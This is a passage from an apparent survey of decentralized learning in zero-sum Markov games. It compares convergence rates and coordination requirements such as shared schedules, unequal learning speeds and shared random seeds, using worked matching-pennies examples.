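By the theorem, the number of rounds in which the term exceeds any threshold $u$ is at most of order $u^{-9}$, ignoring logarithms and the size of the game. The term's average over $T$ rounds is then at most about $u+u^{-9}/T$. Choosing $u=T^{-1/10}$ makes both parts equal to $T^{-1/10}$, which is the stated rate.

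Path convergence rules out the endless cycling of multiplicative weights, because the players use near-equilibrium policies in all but a vanishing share of rounds. In the long run, neither player does worse than the value of the game. But path convergence doesn't guarantee good policies in states the players don't visit. In the coin game with a low-stakes and a high-stakes state, suppose the players stopped visiting the high-stakes state early on. The mismatcher's policy there could be terrible without affecting the measure, and a new opponent who steered play into that state would profit.

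### How much the exchange was worth

The table compares the guarantees. The last column ignores constants and logarithms and shows only how the exponents translate into rounds.

| Method | Feedback | What the players exchange or schedule | Gap after $t$ rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues, Markov games | Exact payoff vectors | Entropy values every round | $t^{-1}$, final round | $10^{2}$ |
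| Chen, Ma and Zhou, Markov games | Bandit | Entropy values, joint batches | $t^{-1/5.5}$, final policy | $10^{11}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, matrix games | Bandit | Nothing | $t^{-1/8}$, every round | $10^{16}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, irreducible games | Bandit | Nothing | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$, every round | Over $10^{18}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, all Markov games | Bandit | Nothing | $t^{-1/10}$, path average | $10^{20}$ |

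Most of the first row's advantage comes from the feedback. Each round supplies exact expected payoffs in every state, whereas a bandit player gets one noisy payoff for one action in one state. The constants are also far from practical. Cen and colleagues' theorem requires $\eta\le(1-\gamma)^3/(32000\,|\mathcal S|)$, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. With ten states and $\gamma=0.9$, the step size can be at most about three billionths.

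The second row is a fairer comparison, and in 2023 it suggested that not sending 65 numbers per state raised the number of rounds from $10^{11}$ to $10^{18}$. However, the two methods also differ in other ways, since one freezes policies for long batches and the other updates them at every step.

Later work showed that much of the loss came from the algorithm. In 2025, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* improved the rate for matrix games with bandit feedback from $t^{-1/8}$ to $t^{-1/5}$ by converting a learner whose average policy converges into one whose current policy does. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, report that the optimal rates for players who can't see each other's moves are now known to be $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability and $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation. Fiegel and colleagues proved a lower bound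 of order $t^{-1/4}$ for such players.

In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ for Markov games under the same feedback and travel-time assumption as Cai and colleagues' second algorithm. By the table's measure, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes $10^8$ rounds. This fully uncoupled method now has a better exponent than the one that exchanged entropies. The dependence on travel time improves from $L^{2+1/\nu}$ to $(L+1)^{1/4}$, and the players need to know neither $L$ nor the length of play.

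Zhang replaces the entropy bonus with a log barrier, $\sum_a\ln x(a)$. As an action's probability $p$ falls, the barrier's derivative with respect to $p$ grows like $1/p$, while entropy's grows only like $\ln(1/p)$. Bandit estimates also grow like $1/p$, so the log barrier matches their noise better. The value update again omits the bonus.

The other main change is that Zhang uses two values per state instead of one. In Cai and colleagues' algorithm, a single value both averages out the noise in the rewards, which calls for quick updates, and defines the payoff table that the policies are learning, which calls for slow ones. In Zhang's algorithm, a fast moving average $z$ estimates what the state is currently worth. A second value $w$ defines the payoff tables and moves towards $z$ in small, capped steps, only after play has passed through every state at least once since the last change.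 Each time $w$ is updated, the players also lower $\tau$, more slowly if $w$ is still far from $z$. When $\tau$ is small, the steps of $w$ are proportional to $\tau^4$, and it takes about $\tau^{-4}$ such passes to bring the bonus down to $\tau$. The duality gap is proportional to $\tau$, which gives the rate of $t^{-1/4}$.

The players therefore change their payoff tables and step sizes together, much as they would under an agreed schedule. But they don't need to agree on a block length, because the timing comes from the states, which both observe. Both also compute the same $z$, $w$ and $\tau$ from the same rewards, provided that they start with the same values and run the same program. Zhang also covers the case where only one player runs the program. Against any opponent whose policy eventually settles down, that player's policy comes to earn as much as a best response, which is the stronger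 form of rationality that Bowling and Veloso asked for.

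## Two-player zero-sum games: synchronised updates and unequal learning speeds

Zhang's players take their timing from the states, but several earlier methods set the timing before play starts. Some require both players to keep their policies fixed for the same stretch of steps, and others require one player to learn much more slowly than the other. Both requirements exist because a learner can't measure the value of its actions while the opponent keeps changing its policy.

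### Optimistic gradient steps with a slow critic

Wei and colleagues start from optimistic gradient descent/ascent, a relative of optimistic multiplicative weights that has no entropy bonus. In a matrix game with payoff table $Q$, player 1 keeps a main policy $\hat x$ and plays a second policy $x$:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=\Pi\{\hat x_t+\eta Qy_t\},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi\{\hat x_{t+1}+\eta Qy_t\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ returns the nearest probability distribution, and $Qy_t$ lists what each of player 1's actions would have earned in round $t$. The first step moves the main policy, and the second uses the same payoffs again as a forecast of the next round. Player 2 does the same with $-Q^\top x_t$.

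In matching pennies with $\eta=0.1$, ordinary gradient steps move the players about 2% further from equilibrium every round. Optimistic steps bring them about 2% closer, which halves the distance about every 33 rounds. Since no bonus shifts the equilibrium, the players approach the Nash equilibrium itself.

In a Markov game, where the payoff tables themselves change as the players learn, Wei and colleagues slow the tables down with a critic, a running estimate $V^s$ of what each state is worth. The table for round $t$ uses the critic's values from the round before:

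$$Q^s_t(a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V^{s'}_{t-1}\big],\qquad V^s_t=(1-\alpha_t)V^s_{t-1}+\alpha_t\,(x^s_t)^\top Q^s_t\,y^s_t.$$

The critic's step size is $\alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t}$ with $H=\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the newest estimate gets a weight of 0.175 in round 100 and 0.02 in round 1,000, so the tables change more and more slowly.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the policies and the equilibrium. In a matrix game, large policy movements in the previous round can increase this distance slightly, but large movements in the current round reduce it by more. When the table changes, the distance can also grow because the table has shifted since the last round or is still far from its equilibrium version. Wei and colleagues show that both increases come from earlier policy movements, weighted by the critic's step sizes, plus a remainder that fades as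 those step sizes go to zero. The reductions from current policy movements then outweigh these increases.

So far, the players share only their step sizes and the timing of the rounds. They need to agree on a schedule only when they must estimate payoffs from experience.

### Holding still for the same $L$ steps

In the learning version, each round becomes a block of $L$ steps. As in Chen, Ma and Zhou's batches, both players keep their policies fixed during the block, apart from a little extra randomness. For each state and action, each player averages its rewards plus the discounted values of the next states. Both players then update their policies once, at the end of the block.

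Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies breaks this rule halfway through a block of 1,000 rounds, switching from showing heads 70% of the time to 30%. Heads earned the matcher an average of $+0.4$ before the switch and earns $-0.4$ after it, so the average over the block is about 0. The matcher concludes that its opponent is flipping a fair coin, a policy the mismatcher never used. It therefore keeps its own policy, although showing tails would now earn an average of 0.4 a round. More data would not help, because the average would still be about 0 over a million rounds with a switch in the middle.

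With several states, the damage varies by state. The matcher's estimates reflect the old payoffs in states visited mostly before the switch and the new payoffs in states visited mostly afterwards, so they describe different opponents in different states. Wei and colleagues' theorems allow an error of $\varepsilon$ in each block, but their bound on the average duality gap then contains a term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ that more rounds cannot remove.

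To keep the error at $\varepsilon$, the players need a block length of about

$$L\approx\frac{|\mathcal A|^3+|\mathcal B|^3}{(1-\gamma)\,\mu\,\varepsilon^3},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $1/\mu$ is the longest expected travel time between two states under any policies. The power of three has a simple explanation. An average needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, and the extra randomness guarantees that a player tries its rarest action in only a fraction of order $\varepsilon$ of its visits. With two actions each, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a travel time of 10 steps, the formula gives 1.6 million steps. With a travel time of 100 steps it gives 16 million.

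The players therefore need to know something about the game in advance. They must choose $L$ before they start, and $\mu$ depends on the worst pair of policies they might ever use, so measuring travel times under the current pair isn't enough. If $L$ is too small, a player may reach the end of a block without trying some action in some state, and the algorithm then records a payoff of zero for it. Payments in Wei and colleagues' model lie between 0 and 1, so zero makes the untried action look as good as possible to the player who pays and as bad as possible to the one who receives. A player who notices the missing data can't extend the block alone, and the opponent doesn't know about the gap because each player's action counts are private.

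The table splits the total number of steps into policy updates and steps per block. It leaves out all constants, so its numbers reflect only the exponents.

| Target | Policy updates | Steps per block | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duality gap of 0.1 | $10^2$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ |
| Average duality gap of 0.01 | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Squared distance of 0.01 | $10^2$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ |
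| Squared distance of 0.0001 | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ | $10^{16}$ |

In general, reaching an average gap of $\xi$ takes about $1/\xi^8$ steps, and reaching a squared distance of $\xi$ takes about $1/\xi^4$. The second exponent is smaller only because the distance is squared. A squared distance of 0.0001 is a distance of 0.01, and reaching it takes about as many steps as reaching an average gap of 0.01. The distance result is still stronger in one respect, because it applies to the final policies, while the gap result is an average over all rounds.

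The constants are very large. With ten states and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem allows a policy step size $\eta$ of at most $10^{-7}$, and the total for the average gap contains $1/\eta^5$, which is then at least $10^{35}$. The total for the distance also contains $1/C^{10}$, where $C$ measures how steeply the gap rises as the policies leave equilibrium. In matching pennies, $C$ is about 1.4. If the stakes in a single state are a hundred times lower, $C$ can be a hundred times smaller, which multiplies the bound by $10^{20}$. These totals are proven upper bounds, so actual play may converge much faster.

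Cai and colleagues' players, who update at every step, need no such blocks.

### Exploration phases that need not line up

In *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, Arslan and Yüksel (2015) also freeze policies, but they use the time to learn a full best response instead of taking a single gradient step. During each exploration phase, a player follows a fixed deterministic policy, apart from occasional random actions, and runs Q-learning, the standard single-agent method for estimating each action's value if the player acts optimally afterwards. Because nobody changes policy during the phase, each player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and its estimates become accurate if the phase is long enough.

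At the end of the phase, a player keeps its policy if it is within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best one according to its estimates. Otherwise, the player switches to a randomly chosen near-best policy with probability $1-\lambda$ and keeps its current one with probability $\lambda$. This reluctance to switch, called inertia, prevents players from switching simultaneously forever. Suppose two players both want their coins to match, but one shows heads and the other shows tails. If both always switched, their coins would never match. With $\lambda=0.2$, exactly one of them switches with probability $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$, after which the coins match and neither player wants to switch.

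The phase lengths are the only setting the players must share. Each player can choose its own tolerance, inertia, step sizes and rate of random actions, although the tolerance and the rate of random actions must be below thresholds that depend on the game. If the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium in every late phase with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the policies converge with probability 1.

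These guarantees apply to weakly acyclic games. In such a game, players starting from any deterministic policies can reach a deterministic equilibrium through some sequence of best responses, with one player changing policy at a time. The class includes all games with a common reward and potential games, but only some zero-sum games. For example, it includes zero-sum games in which each player has one action that is always better than the others. It excludes matching pennies because one player always gains by switching. When both show heads, the mismatcher switches to tails, then the matcher follows, and the switching continues without end.

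Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, let each player choose its own phase lengths. One player may then change policy in the middle of another's phase, which causes the same problem as the switch in matching pennies. Marden, Young and colleagues had argued informally in 2009, for games without states, that inertia alone could make up for the lack of a shared schedule. Yongacoglu and colleagues turn this argument into a proof, but find that the learning rate also matters.

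The original algorithm uses step sizes that shrink during a phase, for example $1/n$ at the $n$-th use of an action. Suppose an action earned 1 on each of its first 1,000 uses, and the opponent then changes policy so that the action earns 0. With steps of $1/n$, the estimate is the average of all the action's rewards so far, and it takes another 9,000 uses to fall to 0.1. With a constant step of 0.08, it takes 28 uses, however long the old policy lasted. But with a constant step the estimate never settles completely. In a game with one state, its random error stays at about a fifth of the noise in a single reward.

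Fast correction only helps if the other players sometimes keep their policies fixed, and inertia makes this happen. The proof groups the players' updates into bursts. In each burst, every player gets at least one chance to change its policy, and after the burst nobody may change for at least $T/N$ steps, where $T$ is the minimum phase length and $N$ the number of players. With positive probability, inertia keeps all players but one from changing policy during a burst. Everyone's estimates can then catch up during the quiet period. Over a run of such bursts, the players follow a best-response path to equilibrium. Once there, they usually find no reason to change policy based on their estimates.

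The players therefore no longer need a common timetable, but their phase lengths must still fall within a common range. Every phase must last between $T$ and $RT$ steps for some fixed ratio $R$, and $T$ must be large enough for $R$ and for all the players' learning rates. Without an upper limit, a player with phases of 1,000 steps could change its policy a thousand times during another player's million-step phase. Agreeing on a range is much easier than agreeing on exact times, since it requires no common clock and tolerates errors in communicating the lengths. The guarantee is slightly weaker than before. With constant learning rates, the players are at equilibrium with high probability at any late time, but they may occasionally leave it.

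Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated a game with two players and two states, one with low penalties and one with high penalties. The players do best by matching actions in the low-penalty state and mismatching in the high-penalty one, where a mismatch leads back to the low-penalty state 90% of the time, compared with 25% for a match. Each player drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps. The share of the 500 runs at equilibrium rose from 26% at the start to 62% after 10,000 steps, 97% after 30,000 and 98% after 40,000. The proof guarantees much less. With the simulation's inertia of 0.2 and ratio of 3, its lower bound on the chance of reaching equilibrium within two bursts is at most $0.2^{16}$, or about 7 in a trillion.

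This doesn't replace Wei and colleagues' timetable in zero-sum games that require mixed policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues note that their approach extends to general games if the goal is only convergence to a set of policies closed under best responses. In matching pennies, the smallest such set contains all four pairs of pure policies, so the guarantee rules out none of them.

### One slow learner and one fast one

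Another option is to slow one player down instead of freezing both. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) does this with policy gradients, a family of methods in which each player uses its own rewards to adjust its policy slightly after each episode. The game has some chance of ending at every step, and each player sees only the states and its own actions and rewards.

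To reach an accuracy of $\epsilon$, the slow player uses a step size of order $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player uses one of order $\epsilon^6$. The fast player's steps are about 32,000 times larger for $\epsilon=0.1$ and a billion times larger for $\epsilon=0.01$.

At such different speeds, the slow player's policy hardly changes while the fast player learns, so the fast player is always close to a best response. The slow player therefore faces nearly the worst possible opponent for each of its policies. Its gradient steps improve its worst-case payoff and lead towards the policy that maximises that payoff, which is an equilibrium policy.

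Daskalakis and colleagues show that if either player's gradient nearly vanishes, that player is already close to a best response. This matters because the worst-case result is not a convex function of the policy, so gradient steps could otherwise get stuck. If episodes rarely start in states that matter later, the gradient contains little information about those states, so the guarantee is weaker and learning takes longer.

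In matching pennies, suppose the matcher learns slowly and starts by playing heads with probability $p=0.6$. The mismatcher soon learns to play tails every time, so the matcher loses 0.2 a round on average and lowers $p$. When $p$ falls below one half, the mismatcher switches to heads, which pushes $p$ back up. The matcher ends up playing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. Both actions are then nearly best responses for the mismatcher, so it can keep switching between them. The duality gap therefore stays large.

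The theorem covers only the slow player. Averaged over all episodes, the slow player's policies do at most $\epsilon$ worse against their worst-case opponent than an equilibrium policy would. Running the method twice, with the roles swapped for the second run, and keeping the slow player's result each time gives a policy for each side. For someone who controls both players, this only doubles the amount of training.

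If the players had separate owners, the owners would first have to agree which player learns slowly. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the players coordinate their learning rates in advance. They define "strong independence" as a setting where players may not agree on different step sizes or any other difference in roles. The agreement requires very little information, just one bit for the roles and a pair of step sizes. But if both players choose the slow rate, or both choose the fast one, they are back to gradient steps of equal size, which can cycle.

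The fast role is more attractive during learning. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and all constants ignored, the slow matcher needs about 3 billion rounds to get from $p=0.6$ to a fair coin, losing an average of 0.1 per round. The guarantee limits its average loss over the whole run, but the run may be very long. The slow player is also slow to exploit mistakes. Against a mismatcher who keeps showing heads 70% of the time, it would need about 40 billion rounds to move from a fair coin to showing heads every time, while a fast player in the same position would need about a million. In return, the slow player ends up with a policy that is safe against new opponents, whereas the fast mismatcher may be showing tails every time when learning stops, which a new opponent could exploit.

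Older evidence also suggests that the asymmetry is useful. As Daskalakis and colleagues recount, Anne Condon showed in 1990 that in simple games where only one player acts in each state, play can cycle if both players best-respond or if both use policy iteration, a standard method for improving a policy step by step. Play converges if one player uses policy iteration and the other best-responds.

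But players with equal learning speeds may still reach equilibrium if they use a better update. Daskalakis and colleagues also tried the extragradient method, in which both players take a trial step, compute gradients there, and use those gradients for the actual step. It converged in their experiments, although it oscillated on the way in one game, but they could not prove that it always converges. The usual proof requires that the players' joint gradient step never points away from equilibrium, and they found a game with one state and two actions per player in which it does. Wei and colleagues used a slow critic to prove convergence with equal learning rates, but their players need joint blocks to estimate payoffs.

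*A Natural Actor-Critic Framework for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Alacaoglu, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states openly that the players in its two-stage algorithms must "agree on an etiquette" before they start, and describes this as feasible in self-play, for instance. The players see the joint reward and the next state but not each other's actions or policies. With this agreement, the number of samples they need matches the best known results for policy gradients with a single learner. The method also did better than an optimistic gradient method for Markov games in experiments on a two-player bandit problem and the board game Alesia.

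### Two speeds inside each player

In *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), both players run the same two updates, one fast and one slow, so neither has to freeze its policy or take an assigned role.

In each state, a player keeps a fast estimate $q(a)$ of what each of its own actions is worth, and a slow estimate $v$ of what the state is worth. It chooses actions by the quantal response formula, $\pi(a)\propto\exp(q(a)/\tau)$, which is also called a smoothed best response, with $\tau$ as its temperature. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving $r$ and moving to $s'$, it updates

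$$q_s(a)\leftarrow q_s(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\pi_s(a)}\big(r+\gamma v_{s'}-q_s(a)\big),\qquad v_s\leftarrow v_s+\beta\Big(\sum_{a'}\pi_s(a')q_s(a')-v_s\Big).$$

Dividing by $\pi_s(a)$ compensates for how seldom a player updates the estimates of rare actions. The algorithm caps the resulting step at 1.

The value step $\beta$ shrinks faster than $\alpha$, so the fast estimates can follow the opponent's current behaviour while the payoff tables barely change. The difference in speed can be small. Sayin and colleagues' simulations use $\alpha=n^{-0.9}$ and $\beta=n^{-1}$ after $n$ visits to a state, so $\alpha$ is about twice $\beta$ after 1,000 visits and about four times $\beta$ after a million.

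Both players use the same formulas for the step sizes and the temperature, but they don't need a timetable, because the formulas depend only on how many times a state has been visited, which both players can count.

The tradeoff is a weaker kind of convergence. If the temperature falls slowly to zero and play keeps returning to every state whatever the players do, the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and a weighted average of each player's past policies converges to equilibrium. The theorem does not establish a convergence rate or guarantee that the players' current policies converge.

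A player can estimate values accurately and still have a bad policy, because dividing payoffs by a small $\tau$ magnifies errors. With $\tau=0.01$, a matcher that believes heads is worth 0.01 and tails $-0.01$, when both are worth 0, shows heads 88% of the time, even though its estimate of the game's value is off by less than 0.01.

Chen and colleagues obtained what Sayin and colleagues lacked, a bound after finitely many steps on the policies being played. Their players also keep estimates $q$, but instead of adopting the smoothed best response at once, they move towards it gradually:

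$$\pi_s\leftarrow\pi_s+\beta\big(\mathrm{softmax}(q_s/\tau)-\pi_s\big).$$

Here softmax is the formula that Sayin and colleagues use to turn estimates into probabilities. The policies and estimates change at every step of an inner loop of $K$ steps, while the state values stay fixed. At the end of the loop, each player sets the value of every state to $\sum_a\pi_s(a)q_s(a)$ before starting the next one. With $\gamma=0.9$, and ignoring a factor equal to the number of loops, the bound on the error from the initial values falls by roughly 5% per loop, so about 90 loops reduce it a hundredfold. With suitably shrinking step sizes, the error from the inner loop falls like $K^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithms.

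These rates hold for a fixed temperature $\tau$, which leaves the same kind of permanent bias as an entropy bonus. In a matrix game with two actions per player and payoffs between $-1$ and 1, keeping the bias below 0.01 requires a $\tau$ of at most about 0.007. At that temperature, the smallest probability that the proof can guarantee for an action is about $10^{-120}$, and a player has to try an action to learn its value. The bound on the number of samples therefore grows exponentially as the target gap shrinks. Chen and colleagues attribute this growth to their exploration method, which they kept simple to study a natural learning rule. The guaranteed probability is a worst case, and in matching pennies, for example, players near equilibrium use both actions about equally often.

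The players must run these loops in step because the proof treats each inner loop as a matrix game with fixed payoff tables. If player 2's loop ended earlier, player 2 would switch to a new payoff table in the middle of player 1's loop and start moving towards a different policy.

Unequal loops would also make the players disagree more about values. Suppose player 1 receives 1 from player 2 at every step, $\gamma=0.9$ and both start with values of 0. After nine loops, player 1 values the game at 6.13. If player 2 has already finished ten, it values the game at $-6.51$. These values don't add up to zero, so the game the players are learning is not quite zero-sum. In this example, the disagreement shrinks by 10% with every further loop. A small difference in timing might therefore do little harm in the long run, but the theorem doesn't cover unequal loops. The schedule is at least milder than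 Wei and colleagues' blocks because the players freeze only their values, so neither has to keep playing a losing policy until the loop ends.

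## Two-player zero-sum games: a shared seed and the price of not seeing the opponent's moves

Schedules and unequal learning speeds help a player measure its payoffs accurately. But near equilibrium even accurate payoffs contain little information, because a player's actions earn almost the same. Fiegel and colleagues showed that this limits how fast the players' current policies can converge. If the players can't see each other's moves, no algorithm can guarantee that the duality gap of their current policies shrinks faster than about $t^{-1/4}$, while average policies can reach $t^{-1/2}$ with the same bandit feedback.

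Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes $10^4$ rounds at the rate $t^{-1/2}$, $10^8$ rounds at $t^{-1/4}$, and $10^{16}$ rounds at $t^{-1/8}$, the rate that Cai and colleagues proved in 2023.

### Why learning stalls near equilibrium

Fiegel and colleagues' argument uses a family of games with two actions per player. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the table gives the probability that player 1 must pay 1 to player 2:

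$$M^{\varepsilon}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac23-\varepsilon & \tfrac13+\varepsilon\\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac23\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose player 1 knows that $\varepsilon$ is either $0.01$ or $-0.01$, but not which. In both games, player 2's equilibrium policy is to flip a fair coin, because each row then gives player 1 an expected loss of exactly $\tfrac12$. Player 1's equilibrium policy depends on the game: player 1 should play row 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is 0.515 in one game and 0.485 in the other. Every policy for player 1 has a duality gap of at least $|\varepsilon|/2$ in at least one of the two games, so player 1 has to find out which game it is in.

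If player 2 plays column 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, the two rows cost player 1

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{\delta}{3}-2\delta\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12-\tfrac{\delta}{3}.$$

The unknown $\varepsilon$ appears only in the product $\delta\varepsilon$. If player 2 always plays column 1, the expected loss from row 1 is 0.657 in one game and 0.677 in the other, and player 1 can tell the games apart in a few thousand rounds. With $\delta=0.01$, the expected losses are 0.5031 and 0.5035, a difference 50 times smaller, so player 1 needs about 2,500 times as many rounds to detect it. If player 2 chooses columns by flipping a fair coin, player 1 can't learn anything about $\varepsilon$.

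Player 1 therefore learns only while player 2 is away from equilibrium, but last-iterate convergence requires player 2 to approach it. To see what rate is possible, suppose that the gap shrinks like $t^{-r}$. The gap is at least $|\delta|/3$ when $\varepsilon=0$, so $\delta_t$ must also shrink like $t^{-r}$. By round $T$, player 1 has to detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-r}$. Each round provides evidence of order $(\delta_t\varepsilon)^2$, which adds up to

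$$\varepsilon^2\sum_{t\le T}\delta_t^2\;\approx\;T^{-2r}\,T^{1-2r}=T^{1-4r}.$$

Player 1 can tell the games apart only if this total doesn't vanish, so $r$ can be at most $\tfrac14$. If only the average policies had to converge, player 2 could keep $\delta$ large, the evidence would total $T^{1-2r}$, and $r=\tfrac12$ would be possible.

Player 2 could also stay close to equilibrium in most rounds and deviate strongly in a few. Whether this helps depends on how one measures the gap. Player 2 may deviate fully with probability $t^{-r}$ and keep the expected gap at $t^{-r}$. The evidence is of order $T^{1-3r}$, which allows $r=\tfrac13$. The root-mean-square gap penalises large deviations more, so player 2 may deviate only with probability $t^{-2r}$, and the limit on $r$ is again $\tfrac14$. In general, the theorem gives a limit of $t^{-1/(2+p)}$ for $(\mathbb E[\mathrm{gap}^p])^{1/p}$ with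 $p$ between 0 and 2.

The proven bound on the root-mean-square gap is $t^{-1/4}/236$, which is below 0.01 from the first round. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that reaching a gap of 0.01 takes $10^8$ rounds. That figure comes from the exponent alone and ignores the constant $1/236$.

### What the theorem assumes

The formal assumption is that neither player observes player 2's sampled actions. Both players' policies may depend on player 1's past actions, on past payoffs and on random numbers that the players drew beforehand, but not on player 2's past actions, so player 2 must ignore its own actions too. Fiegel and colleagues consider this reasonable because player 2 already knows its equilibrium policy in these games and has nothing to learn.

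Taken literally, though, the assumption excludes most payoff-based learners. EXP3, for example, uses a player's own last action in every update. If player 2 remembers its moves, it could also hint at them through its later play. Such hints would be weak if player 2 has to stay near equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't rule out that they help.

The theorem covers more than independent learners because it also allows both players to use the same random numbers. A shared seed therefore can't beat the limit either.

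### What the opponent's moves are worth

If player 1 could see which column player 2 chose, it could estimate each entry of the table separately. Near equilibrium in the game $M^\varepsilon$, each pair of moves comes up in about a quarter of the rounds, so player 1 could estimate $\varepsilon$ from how often row 1 against column 1 yields a payoff. Fiegel and colleagues remark that seeing the opponent's moves would restore the rate of $t^{-1/2}$, provided the players use every action in a sizeable fraction of rounds.

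In many games they don't, because the equilibrium never uses some of the actions. A simple remedy is for each player to choose a random action with a small probability $\lambda$. A pair of moves that neither player would otherwise choose then comes up in a fraction of order $\lambda^2$ of the rounds, so after $t$ rounds its estimated payoff has an error of order $1/(\lambda\sqrt t)$. The random actions add about $\lambda$ to the gap. The best compromise is $\lambda=t^{-1/4}$, which gives a rate of $t^{-1/4}$, no better than the rate when players can't see each other's moves.

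Hait and colleagues reached a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability. Their players estimate the payoff table, solve the estimated game with a log-barrier bonus, and keep the resulting policies until the number of rounds has doubled. They update only about 27 times in $10^8$ rounds, but they must update together, so they also need an agreed schedule. The bound is of order $d^2/\sqrt t$ for $d$ actions per player. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improved it to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is optimal up to logarithms. With ten actions and a target gap of 0.01, this reduces the number of rounds from about $10^8$ to $10^5$, again ignoring constants.

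Zhang's players update in every round and need no further messages or seed. Both see the same moves and payoffs and run the same program, so each can calculate the other's current policy as well as its own. Visible moves let the players coordinate as well as estimate payoffs. Hait and colleagues list several settings where moves are visible, such as companies that see each other's prices, but competing companies would not normally run the same program.

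Seeing the moves doesn't help with every learning rule. Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, studied players who see each other's moves in two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed. Their theorem covers rules with three properties:

- Total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt t$, the best possible order against an arbitrary opponent.
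- The player responds only to how often the opponent has chosen each action so far.
- In any given round, the response always moves in the same direction as that frequency rises.

If both players use such rules, their policies can't converge to equilibrium with probability 1.

A learner with such low regret has to react to very small changes, including those that arise by chance. If the opponent starts playing heads every time, the learner must shift its policy noticeably within about $\sqrt t$ rounds, or its regret becomes too large. But a fair coin can produce a surplus of that size. In a million flips, the number of heads typically differs from half a million by about 500. Suppose the mismatcher flips a fair coin every round and the matcher uses multiplicative weights with the usual step size of $1/\sqrt t$, here 0.001. A surplus of 500 heads raises the matcher's log-odds of heads by 2,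 so it shows heads 88% of the time.

Muthukumar and colleagues extend the result to optimistic rules, which do converge when players see each other's exact probabilities. The players in Hait and colleagues' paper avoid the problem because they estimate the payoff table, and a random excess of heads doesn't change the payoff for a match.

### One random number for both players

Fiegel and colleagues matched their limit for players who cannot see each other's moves by separating exploration from good play. Their algorithm, Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, runs a standard learner in the background for each player. The learner they use is EXP3-IX, a version of EXP3 with steadier payoff estimates, whose average policies converge at the rate $t^{-1/2}$. In an exploration round, both players play by their background learners and update them. In all other rounds, both play the average policies their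 learners have produced so far.

When the gap is measured by its root mean square, the players explore in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/2}$. By round $10^8$ they have explored about 20,000 times, so the average policies have a gap of about $1/\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx0.007$, ignoring constants. They still explore in one round in 10,000, when the gap may be as large as 1, and these rounds contribute up to 0.01 to the root mean square. Both contributions shrink like $t^{-1/4}$.

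Both players have to explore in the same rounds. If player 1 explores alone in the game $M^\varepsilon$, player 2's play is almost a fair coin flip, so player 1 learns almost nothing. If player 2 explores alone, player 1's background learner isn't running. With separate coin flips, both would explore together in round $t$ with probability $1/t$, which gives about 19 joint explorations in $10^8$ rounds, compared with 20,000 with a shared seed. The proof also requires common rounds because it adds the two players' regrets, and their payoffs cancel only if both regrets refer to the same rounds.

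The players can arrange this by sharing a single random number $u$ between 0 and 1. Each player starts a running total at $u$, adds the exploration probability for each round, and explores whenever the total reaches a new whole number. With $u=0.4$, the totals after the first six rounds are 1.40, 2.11, 2.68, 3.18, 3.63 and 4.04, so the players explore in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6. With $u=0.9$, they would explore in rounds 1, 2, 3 and 5. Because $u$ is uniformly random, the players explore in each round with exactly the intended probability.

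Fiegel and colleagues concede that players who need a common seed are "not truly uncoupled in the usual sense". They add that the background learners ignore the rounds of good play, so those rounds serve only to meet the guarantee. They also note that the players must compute average policies almost every round, which last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid. Even with the guarantee, exploration becomes rarer but never stops, so there will always be later rounds in which the players may be far from equilibrium.

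The seed may be easy to obtain. In a zero-sum game both players see the same payoff, so they could begin by playing uniformly at random and comparing payoffs in pairs of rounds. They write down a 1 if the first payoff is larger, a 0 if the second is larger, and nothing if the two tie. Both digits are equally likely, and thirty of them determine $u$ to within a billionth. (If the payoffs always tie, every policy is an equilibrium.) But the players would have to agree on this opening beforehand, so they would need to share a schedule instead of a seed.

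### Regularisation with a known horizon

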